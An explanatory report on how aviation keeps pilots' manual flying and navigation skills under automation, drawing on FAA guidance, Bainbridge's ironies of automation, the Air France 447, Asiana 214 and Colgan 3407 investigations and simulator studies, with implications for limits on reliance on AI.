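# Keeping unaided skills in aviation and navigation, and what it implies for limits on reliance on AI

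## Automation, unaided skill and what a reliance threshold is

When a machine takes over a task and does it well, someone has to decide how much unaided skill people must keep. *Unaided skill* is the ability to do a task to a stated standard without the automated system that normally does it or helps with it. Airlines, navies and their regulators have faced this decision for decades, mostly over flying aircraft by hand and finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. Organisations that hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same decision.

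The rules require airline pilots to have far more manual flying skill than they use from day to day. Pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of their flight time, usually takeoff and landing, according to *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency adds, citing its binding training rules, that pilots must be able to fly by hand at any moment, and for a whole flight if necessary.

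Several parties decide how pilots keep that ability. The FAA writes regulations, which bind airlines, and advisory circulars like this one, which do not. Each airline writes its own policy on when crews may switch the automation off. The captain then decides on each flight, weighing the weather, the traffic, the condition of the aircraft and the experience of the crew. The FAA encourages hand-flying on ordinary flights and wants airline and pilot to share responsibility for it. The circular does not specify how much hand-flying pilots should do, and it advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

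### What the equipment does and what it leaves to the crew

A pilot controls an aircraft by changing its pitch (nose up or down), roll (wings banked to one side), yaw (nose left or right) and engine thrust. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), a guide for aircraft manufacturers, defines the autopilot as typically controlling pitch, roll and yaw. The autothrottle, or autothrust, controls the engines. The flight director calculates the control inputs that would put the aircraft on the desired path and displays them as bars on an instrument. The pilot steers by following the bars, because the flight director does not move the controls itself. The flight management computer stores the route as a series of waypoints and sends steering and speed commands to the other systems. It determines the aircraft's position using satellite navigation, such as the US Global Positioning System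 (GPS), sensors that track the aircraft's own motion, and radio beacons.

The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter of its *Advanced Avionics Handbook* (2009), describes how the parts work together in a simple turn. A pilot who wants to head due west turns a knob to 270 degrees. The flight director compares that with the present heading and bank, works out the direction and size of the turn, and calculates a bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less. The autopilot's servos, small motors attached to the controls, then carry out the turn. When the pilot couples the autopilot to the flight management computer instead, the pilot doesn't need the knob, because the system steers to each waypoint and moves on to the next. The equipment does what the pilot entered, whether or not it is sensible, and in heading mode it will hold the heading until the fuel runs out.

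The crew still has to enter the route, confirm that the intended mode has engaged, check that the aircraft follows the plan, and be ready to fly manually. They may have to take over without advance notice. The FAA explains that manufacturers must provide a visible and an audible warning when the autopilot disconnects, because a pilot has to take manual control immediately.

The FAA calls flight manual whenever the pilot physically controls pitch, roll, yaw or thrust. Its examples include flying with the autopilot off but the flight director and autothrottle on, where the pilot moves the controls by following a computer's guidance. Flying on *raw data*, the basic instrument readings without the flight director's guidance, takes more mental work. A pilot who descends and turns to join the radio beam marking the runway's centreline has to combine airspeed, altitude, pitch, bank and the speed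 at which the beam is approaching, all while talking to air traffic control. A logged hour of manual flight may include a great deal of this work or almost none, so a rule that counts only hours would not measure how much of it a pilot has done.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how this division of labour affects people. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and her five-page paper deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

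She argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Operators then lose the practice that routine work gave them. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, whereas a novice repeatedly overshoots and undershoots the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the feel for when and how strongly to act, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching replaces little of the lost practice.

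When the automation fails, operators take over because something is wrong, so the process probably needs unusual actions. They need more skill than average when they have less. A clumsy takeover also makes the fault harder to diagnose, since the operator cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from the last correction. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, the kind that hardly ever needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a worry about the next generation, because the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators. Strictly speaking, only those older operators could suffer *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over, because their successors would never have had the skill.

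Bainbridge's reasoning is hard to fault, but she offered little measurement to support it. The process control studies she cited compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones rather than following the same people before and after automation. She did not estimate how fast skill fades or how much practice would preserve it. More direct evidence came later, from simulator tests and from accidents such as the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

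Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, practise in a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Unknown faults can't be simulated, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than set responses. She also described cases where human skill is not the solution. A process that can shut down simply and cheaply should do so automatically. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, only an automatic response is quick enough, and if no reliable one exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Unaided skill matters most between those extremes. Her example is an aircraft in the air, which a person or an automatic system has to stabilise because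 it can't simply be stopped.

A person taking over from automation can also fail with their skill intact. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, and someone who takes over suddenly lacks that knowledge. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model how organisations keep or lose the human ability to check work once an automated checker does most of it. They distinguish an expert who has not followed the current situation, a reviewer who defers to the machine, and a reviewer whose competence has decayed. Only the last has lost unaided skill, and more practice will not by itself fix inattention or deference.

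### Reliance and dependence

*Reliance* means routinely using a system to do a task, whether or not one could do the task without it. *Dependence* means being unable to reach the stated standard without the system.

Two captains at the same airline might have identical records of automation use, both switching the autopilot on a minute after takeoff and off a minute before landing on every flight. In a simulator, an examiner disconnects the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight director at 10,000 feet and asks each captain to fly the rest of the way by hand, within 10 knots of the target speed and 100 feet of each assigned altitude. One does it comfortably, while the other arrives 30 knots too fast, descends through an assigned altitude and has to abandon the approach. They rely on the autopilot equally, but only the captain who failed depends on it. Detecting that difference takes a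 test with the system off, because their autopilot hours are the same. The result holds only for the standard tested, so the captain who passed in calm air might fail in a gusting crosswind.

Aviation sources use looser terms. *Cockpit Automation*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, describes "automation dependency" as a state in which pilots are fully confident of controlling the aircraft only when all its automated functions are in use. This defines dependency by pilots' confidence, which may not match how well they fly. Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study* reports that a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, found many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand-flying. That finding covers both pilots' use of automation and their ability to fly without it. It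 seems to have been unclear how common dependence was, since a working paper for the ICAO Assembly asked the agency to identify its scope worldwide.

These words are similarly unclear in research on AI. Participants in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' ideas about dependence on chatbots, conflated constant use with loss of ability. The classification in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, excludes heavy use by people who still function independently, which is close to the distinction between the two captains. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, "dependence" is nearer to plain reliance and not harmful in itself, while "overreliance" means trusting a system beyond its capability and skipping one's own checks. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*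 (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, lists possible signs of overreliance, such as people accepting a system's wrong suggestions more often than its right ones. People can misplace their trust in this way without losing any skill. For example, a captain who flies well by hand may still follow a wrongly programmed flight director.

### Four kinds of rule

A *reliance threshold* is a stated level of use, practice or unaided performance at which a rule requires action, such as retraining, suspending a privilege or stopping use of the system. Rules that protect against dependence come in four kinds, shown below with invented examples.

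| Kind of rule | What it fixes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Practice floor | A minimum amount of unaided practice in a given period | Every three months each pilot hand-flies four approaches on raw data; a pilot who falls short makes them up in a simulator before flying again |
| Performance floor | A minimum score in an unaided test | Once a year each pilot hand-flies a simulated approach on raw data, within 10 knots and 100 feet of the targets, or retrains |
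| Ceiling on use | A maximum share of the work that the system may do | No pilot may have the autopilot on for more than 90 per cent of the month's flying hours |
| Required backup | A second means of doing the task | A ship that navigates by satellite must carry a sextant, an almanac and an officer qualified to use them |

A minimum practice requirement is easy to check, but it assumes that a given amount of practice maintains a given level of skill. The FAA wants evidence for that assumption before an airline adopts a quota.

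A performance floor is set on the ability itself, so its value depends heavily on how that ability is tested. The FAA warns that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand are well known and repetitive, and may not reveal a pilot's underlying level. A check that begins on final approach, with the aircraft already set up to land, tests little beyond physical control. The FAA suggests less rehearsed exercises, such as a hand-flown visual approach from 20 miles out without a flight director, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control.

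Ceilings on use limit reliance directly but may not maintain skill. They could also do harm, since some airspace procedures require the autopilot's precision. A required backup is of little use unless somebody can use it, which is why the US Navy brought back celestial navigation (finding position from the measured angles of the sun, moon, planets or stars above the horizon) mainly by teaching it again. If the backup is a second machine, it may preserve no human skill.

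A *recency rule* suspends a privilege unless the holder has done the task within a set period. It resembles a practice floor, but it may accept practice with the automation on. US airline pilots may not serve without three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type in the preceding 90 days. Licensed operators of US nuclear reactors keep active status by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. Gan and Gan, who cite both rules, call them practice floors, but as they describe them, neither requires switching any automation off. Pilots usually land by hand, so the 90-day rule secures a little manual flight, but a pilot who touches the controls only for the first and last minute of each trip would still satisfy it.

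### What makes an older rule a useful precedent

An older rule is a useful guide to a new threshold if it guards against a similar failure, its effect is known, and someone can enforce it.

How similar two failures are depends partly on whether the person gets a warning, how much time there is to act, and whether the work can wait. An autopilot that disconnects must sound an alarm. Gan and Gan also consider automated checkers that fail silently, and a rule built around an alarm and a prompt takeover is a weaker model for those.

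Establishing a rule's effect on unaided skill requires comparing that skill with and without the rule, however long or widely the rule has been followed. Aviation has lacked even the data for such a comparison. Gan and Gan recount that in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found the FAA poorly placed to determine how often pilots fly by hand.

Enforcement needs a body that can withhold something people need, such as a licence or permission to operate. The FAA's 90-day rule can ground a pilot, but it requires no unaided practice beyond whatever a landing involves. The agency's advice on hand-flying is directly about unaided skill, but airlines are free to ignore it.

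## What accident investigations found about pilots' manual skills

Accident investigators have gathered the most detailed evidence of what crews do when they have to take over from automation. Flight recorders let them reconstruct a flight almost second by second, and they also examine the pilots' training, the cockpit's design and the airline's procedures. They can recommend changes to regulators, manufacturers and airlines but cannot impose them. Their investigations of three crashes bear closely on hand-flying: Air France flight 447 and Colgan Air flight 3407 in 2009, and Asiana Airlines flight 214 in 2013.

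### Air France 447

An Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. It crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later, killing everyone on board. France's civil aviation investigators, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), reconstructed the flight in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

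The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, at night, in cloud and light turbulence. Ice crystals then probably blocked its pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow and supply the pressure readings computers use to calculate airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. Because the speed measurements disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode without the protection that normally keeps a pilot from stalling the aircraft.

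An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. At high altitude, the angle of attack in normal cruise is already close to the one that sets off the stall warning.

The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls. The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he countered by moving the stick sideways, almost from one stop to the other. He pulled the nose up from about 2.5 degrees above the horizon to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. By then the left-hand display was showing the correct speed again, after 29 seconds of false readings.

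Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously, and it went on for 54 seconds. The pilot selected full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was dropping at roughly 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. Neither copilot referred to the stall warning, and none of the three pilots identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

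The warning system made recovery harder. When the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice the pilot reacted by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

The first minute did not require difficult flying. The BEA simulated the aircraft's behaviour without pilot input and found that it would have rolled gradually, with only small changes in pitch and altitude.

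### Whether the pilots had forgotten how to fly

The BEA attributed the accident to a combination of training, cockpit displays, startle and poor coordination between the copilots, without ranking these factors. Its explanation was broader than a popular summary of the accident, that the pilots had forgotten how to fly.

Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they first qualified on an Airbus. Those exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, and the trainees knew the stall warning was coming. All three pilots had recently rehearsed a loss of airspeed readings in a simulator, but that exercise included none of the failure messages that appeared one after another in the real event.

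The computers had detected that the speed measurements disagreed, but this was not included in any of those messages to the crew. The flight director's bars also vanished and reappeared, at times indicating that the pilot should raise the nose, and he may have followed them. He may have mistaken the shaking of the stalling aircraft for a sign that it was flying too fast. The investigators attributed his first abrupt movements largely to surprise, but could offer only possible reasons why he kept the nose up.

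The copilots also stopped working as a crew. The captain had left without clearly naming his deputy in front of both men. The less experienced copilot was flying, and he never said what flight path he was aiming for. His colleague spent much of the first minute reading out failure messages and then trying to call the captain back, when he should have been watching the aircraft's pitch.

Their flying records show how little hand-flying long-haul work offers.

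| Pilot | Total flying hours | Hours in previous six months | Landings in previous six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 10,988 | 346 | 18 |
| Copilot monitoring (left seat) | 6,547 | 204 | 9 |
| Copilot flying (right seat) | 2,936 | 368 | 16 |

Each pilot made about one landing for every 20 hours of flying. The copilot in the left seat had flown the outbound leg to Rio to gain the recent experience he needed to keep his qualification. The flight met that requirement but gave him no practice in handling the aircraft at 35,000 feet.

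The BEA also examined how other crews had handled the same failure, using thirteen cases of false airspeed readings in cruise on the A330 and the closely related A340 for which there was enough data. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and the stall warning sounded in nine. In one case the readings stayed wrong for three minutes and 20 seconds, much longer than on flight 447. Every aircraft remained within its safe limits of speed and altitude. Apart from five deliberate descents, the crews kept their altitude to within about 1,000 feet. These pilots flew the same highly automated types, so a general inability to fly by hand does not explain the accident well.

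Other weaknesses were widespread, however. None of the thirteen crews appears to have carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which the pilot switches off the automation and sets a known pitch and thrust. Almost all the crews who heard the stall warning thought it irrelevant. In a separate case in 2003, both pilots of an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM reacted to the disconnection by pulling the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. This first reaction was as rough as the one on flight 447, but the TAM pilots believed the stall warnings and pushed the nose down hard, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

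The accident was only partly a case of deskilling. Airline crews do not hand-fly at high altitude, so the copilots had probably never learned to do it. This is closer to Bainbridge's worry about a generation that never works without the automation. They are more likely to have lost the skill of stall recovery, which pilots learn in their first hours of training and rarely use again. The BEA did not compare either copilot's handling with his own earlier performance, so its evidence cannot show whether his skill had faded or he had learned it poorly.

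Air France had some warning of the problem. After earlier incidents, an internal safety review had found poor piloting abilities among some long-haul pilots and some who had trained from scratch for the airline. Both copilots held every required qualification, and the French authority's inspections never revealed their weaknesses. The authority carried out about 80 inspections a year at an airline making 350,000 flights, and crews generally knew what an inspector wanted to see.

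### What the BEA recommended

The BEA issued 41 recommendations, many of them about search and rescue or flight recorders. On manual flying, it asked the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which writes the training rules for European airlines, to require regular practice in hand-flying the approach to a stall and the recovery, including at high altitude. The investigators reasoned that pilots can't improvise manual handling and can only acquire the skill through specific, regular training.

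The investigators also wanted pilots to practise in each of the aircraft's backup control modes and to face surprises in the simulator instead of familiar scenarios. They asked for more realistic simulators and for practical exercises to check that pilots understood the mechanics of high-altitude flight. They favoured compulsory training in particular manoeuvres over a general minimum for practice, and none of their recommendations set a number of hours or approaches that pilots should fly by hand on ordinary flights.

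Several of the BEA's recommendations concerned equipment. It asked regulators to review how the flight director behaves during a stall and how the stall warning behaves at very low measured speeds, and to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display. Under European law, recipients must report what they have done or are considering, but they do not have to adopt the recommendations.

### Asiana 214

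Asiana 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), records that three of the 291 passengers died. Another 40 passengers, eight flight attendants and one of the four pilots were seriously injured. The other 255 people on board had minor injuries or none.

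The crew were making a visual approach, in which pilots judge their path mainly by looking at the runway. The radio beam that normally marks the correct descent angle was out of service, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him.

The aircraft joined the approach about 14 nautical miles out, slightly too high. Air traffic control then asked the crew to maintain 180 knots until five miles from the runway, and they fell further behind in their descent. To lose height faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode that changes altitude at a set speed. The altitude set in the system was above the aircraft, so the autopilot began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That combination of modes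 puts the autothrottle into "hold", where it stays on but no longer controls speed. The display showed the change, but nobody in the cockpit noticed.

From then on the pilot was steering by hand while expecting automation to control the speed. At 500 feet the aircraft appeared nearly on target, with its airspeed passing through the correct 137 knots. The Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive, because the engines were still at idle and the aircraft was descending too fast. The speed kept falling. One of the crew called for a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) 1.5 seconds before impact. The aircraft hit the seawall at 106 knots.

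The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and late decision to go around. It listed two contributing factors: the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, and the poor description of those systems in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, said the crew had relied too much on systems whose interactions they did not fully understand (*NTSB*, in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2014).

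The Asiana accident was mainly a failure of understanding and attention. Adding thrust when the speed is low takes little physical skill, and the pilots had a working speed display. Manual flying still mattered, because a pilot who regularly controls both path and thrust has to keep checking the speed. The NTSB noted that Asiana's policy emphasised full use of the automation and did not encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights. It judged that with more opportunity to hand-fly the 777 in training, the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power, a reasonable but untested conclusion.

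The NTSB made 27 recommendations, including 15 to the FAA and four to Asiana. It asked Asiana to change its automation policy so that pilots would do more manual flying, both in training and on ordinary flights. This went further than the BEA had by including ordinary flights as well as simulator exercises, but it set no minimum amount. The board also recommended that crews switch off both flight directors on a visual approach when they were not following them. On the 777, this also keeps the autothrottle available to control speed. The recommendations to the FAA included a review of the 777's automation design and work on better low-speed warnings, so the board did not expect practice alone to prevent a similar accident.

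### Colgan 3407

On 12 February 2009, less than four months before the Air France 447 crash, a Colgan Air Bombardier Q400, a twin-engine turboprop, stalled while approaching Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house. As on Air France 447, a pilot had pulled the nose up in response to a stall warning. All 49 people aboard and one person on the ground died, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach*.

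In *The anatomy of an accident*, a presentation given soon after the report came out, board member Robert Sumwalt (2010) described a crew who talked almost continuously, mostly about matters unrelated to the flight, and were late with their checklists. The aircraft was too high and too fast. The crew reduced power, lowered the landing gear and moved the propellers to a setting that adds drag, and the speed fell quickly. A red and black bar on the speed display showed that the speed was getting too low, but neither pilot reacted.

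The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall, then activated. The pilot should respond by lowering the nose and adding power. The captain added some power but pulled the column back, which stalled the wings. A second device pushed the column forward to lower the nose, and he pulled against it. The NTSB found no failure of the engines, structure or systems before impact, and both pilots held the required certificates.

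Automation had a small part in this. The autopilot was holding the aircraft level while the speed fell, and it disconnected when the stick shaker activated, so the captain had to take over suddenly. But the Q400 has no autothrottle, so the pilots were setting the power themselves and had no automatic speed control to depend on. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) includes monitoring failures, fatigue, professionalism, stall training and the airline's handling of pilots with training problems in its list of safety issues, but not automation. The captain had failed several flying tests during his career, which suggests that some of his skills had never been secure.

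The Colgan 3407 accident makes it harder to blame Air France 447 simply on autopilot use. The two crews made the same basic error within months of each other, one in a highly automated jet and the other in an aircraft whose power they controlled by hand. Neither crew's stall training had prepared them for an unexpected warning. Colgan 3407 also helped bring about binding US rules that now require airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls in a simulator.

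### How much accident reports can prove

An accident report can show how a failure can happen. Air France 447 showed that a qualified crew can lose control of a flyable aircraft within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, and Asiana 214 showed that an experienced pilot can lose track of which tasks the automation is still doing. Flight recorders make the reports very reliable about what pilots did, but the explanations are less certain, especially about what a pilot was thinking. Reports can also identify a skill that training never covered, such as hand-flying at high altitude, and a regulator can address that gap without knowing how many pilots would fail.

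Accident investigations can't show how common a weakness is. Even the thirteen similar cases that the BEA studied, all successes, are weak evidence about the failure rate. They weren't a random sample, because the investigators could use only cases with adequate records. If they had been random, thirteen successes would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true failure rate of about one in five. At that rate, the chance of thirteen successes in a row would be 0.8 to the power of 13, or about 5.5 per cent.

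The reports also leave out the accidents that automation prevented, because nobody investigates when an autopilot keeps a tired crew's aircraft on course. Fatal accidents have become less frequent, falling from one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to the airline trade association IATA (2026). Automation may have contributed, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also changed, and their effects can't be separated using these totals.

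In-flight loss of control, the category for accidents like Air France 447 and Colgan 3407, is rare. IATA recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025 and classed none of them as in-flight loss of control. The only other year with none was 2020. Loss of control is still a leading cause of deaths in aviation because so few people survive it.

The zero for 2025 is provisional. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) classifies an accident as "Other End State" when there is too little information to classify it otherwise, or when it fits no other category. That category accounted for 279 of the year's 394 deaths on board, including the 241 in the Air India crash at Ahmedabad in June. It also includes the crash of a Honduran turboprop that lost height after takeoff and hit the sea. Later findings could move some of these accidents into the loss-of-control category.

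Final reports exist for only 127 (63 per cent) of the 203 accidents that IATA counted from 2019 to 2023. IATA puts the completion rate at 78 per cent in North America and 19 per cent in Africa, so the published cases overrepresent some countries' airlines and training systems.

So few loss-of-control accidents happen each year that pilots' manual skills could decline for a long time before the accident figures changed noticeably. For the same reason, a rule requiring more hand-flying could succeed or fail without visibly affecting those figures. To estimate how common a weakness is, researchers have to put many pilots through the same failure, as they have since done with false airspeed readings in a simulator.

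## Simulator tests of which flying skills fade

Simulator tests suggest that hand-flying an airliner takes several different skills, and that some of these fade much faster than others.

### Control skills and cognitive skills

In a classic experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer taught two groups to fly on instruments in a simulator, giving one group twice as much training as the other. After four months without practice, both groups took a retest. They could still control the aircraft well, but their recall of procedures had become much worse. Their precision had also slipped in some respects, though not enough to matter in operation.

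Control skills here are scanning the instruments and moving the controls. Cognitive skills include remembering the steps of a procedure, tracking which remain, picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental arithmetic and noticing that something is wrong. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) infer from the 1971 results that pilots who have learned control skills thoroughly need only occasional practice, but that cognitive skills need frequent practice however well a pilot once knew them. They see the same distinction in US rules, which let a pilot fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but allow only six months' inactivity for flying on instruments.

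The people in the 1971 experiment had stopped flying altogether. Airline pilots still fly hundreds of hours a year, although automation does much of the work, and monitoring the automation closely might preserve some of their skills.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and his colleagues tested this with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 623 of them in the past year. Each spent about five hours in a simulator, flying into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. A copilot working with the researchers did routine tasks when asked but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

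The researchers tested control skills under three conditions. In the first, the autopilot and autothrottle flew the route. In the second, the pilot flew by hand, following the flight director, while the autothrottle managed speed. In the third, the pilot flew by hand on raw data. Each pilot hand-flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, which is a go-around along a published route. With the autopilot on, they flew only the arrival. The researchers recorded an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or far enough off course for the deviation needle to reach the end of its scale.

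| Assignment | Errors on autopilot | Errors by hand with flight director | Errors on raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Missed approach: speed | Not flown | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |

None of the differences during the arrival was statistically significant. Still, the speed errors with the flight director on led the researchers to suspect that some pilots did not fully understand how the autothrottle worked without the autopilot. A similar gap in understanding contributed to the Asiana 214 accident.

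The pilots flew the approach well. Across the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed off one of the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway in three of 64 cases, and each time they noticed quickly and went around. They missed three of 96 speed assignments and no altitude assignments. They made more speed errors on the missed approach, missing 12 of 32 assignments in one condition and two of 32 in the other. The paper's table lists the higher figure under raw data (flying without the flight director), but its text attributes that figure to flying with the flight director. The table is more plausible, because a pilot without a flight director has more to scan and work out during a busy climb.

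All 16 pilots said they had practised raw-data flying thoroughly early in their careers, but only two still did so at least sometimes. Eleven at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on. Casner and colleagues judged the pilots' control skills rusty but mostly intact, given how little they practised.

#### Navigation without the computer

The researchers then took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate by VOR, a system of ground radio beacons. The pilots now had to follow the flight's progress and set up the equipment again at each waypoint, which the computer would otherwise do. None of the 16 had been practising this.

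| Navigation task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Keeping to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude for the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |

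Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without any of these errors. The others lost track of where they were and what came next, but they still remembered how to work the equipment, since nearly all of them tuned the beacon and reached it. Four pilots read a lower altitude aloud from the chart but did not descend to it. The four who did not set the final approach course passed at least two nautical miles to one side of the point where they should have abandoned the approach. Another three announced reaching that point at least three miles too early or too late.

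#### Faulty instruments

In the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that alerts crews to instrument failures and introduced three faults. First the pilot's altimeter lagged, and later the pilot's heading indicator showed the wrong heading, but other instruments in the cockpit still showed the correct altitude and heading. Then a blockage made every airspeed reading false, a more complete failure than the one on Air France 447.

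| Pilots who | Altimeter | Heading indicator | All airspeed readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Strayed from altitude or heading, or reached a stall warning | 12 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

The pilots nearly always noticed a problem, but many did not deal with it in time. All five who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who checked. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning activated. Fourteen pilots then correctly lowered the nose, which the pilots of Air France 447 and Colgan 3407 had failed to do, but only five added thrust. Before resolving the problem, half the pilots had at most two stall warnings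 and the other half had between four and 13.

Seven pilots said their airlines' regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. The researchers suggest that such training covers a few familiar failures and does not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones, which agrees with the BEA's criticism of the Air France crew's training. However, a comparison this small could have detected only a very large benefit.

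#### Mind-wandering

About every two minutes, except during the failure tests, a researcher asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. In the control-skill tests, they were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time on autopilot, about 12 per cent when following the flight director by hand, and 7 per cent on raw data. The amount of mind-wandering had no detectable relationship with their control errors.

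Pilots whose minds wandered more did worse on the cognitive tasks. They made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings were false (.76). Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following the flight while the automation navigates lose the ability to navigate themselves. That would explain the correlations, but so would some pilots being less attentive that day, without any loss of skill. The estimates are also imprecise because the study had so few pilots. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation with navigation errors runs from about .09 to .83.

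### Recent practice and total experience

Hardly any of Casner's pilots still flew on raw data, so his team could say little about how much practice helps. Ebbatson studied this question with 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline for his doctoral thesis at Cranfield University in England, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009). He and his colleagues published the main results in the journal *Ergonomics* in 2010.

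Each pilot flew a simulated approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Cloud hid the runway, so the pilot had to climb away on the remaining engine. An examiner scored the flying, and the simulator recorded how far the aircraft strayed and how the pilot moved the controls. Control movements matter because skilled pilots generally achieve the same accuracy with smaller ones.

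The examiners rated 22 per cent of the pilots as merely tolerable, meaning safe enough but not a model for others to follow. All 66 pilots had just completed their annual licence check without a fail grade. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and almost always agreed with the first, so the ratings probably did not just reflect one examiner's personal judgement.

Total flying hours had no significant relationship with any aspect of performance. Pilots who had spent more of their careers on older, less automated aircraft used somewhat gentler control inputs but did not keep the aircraft closer to its path. The number of approaches flown by hand in the past month, which averaged three and ranged from none to ten, predicted performance better. Pilots who had flown more of them held their speed more steadily on the approach. The correlation between recent approaches and variation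 in speed was −.44 after allowing for total hours, a moderate relationship that accounts for about 19 per cent of the differences between pilots. Recent practice was significantly related to 12 of Ebbatson's 74 measures. Chance alone would produce three or four such results, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

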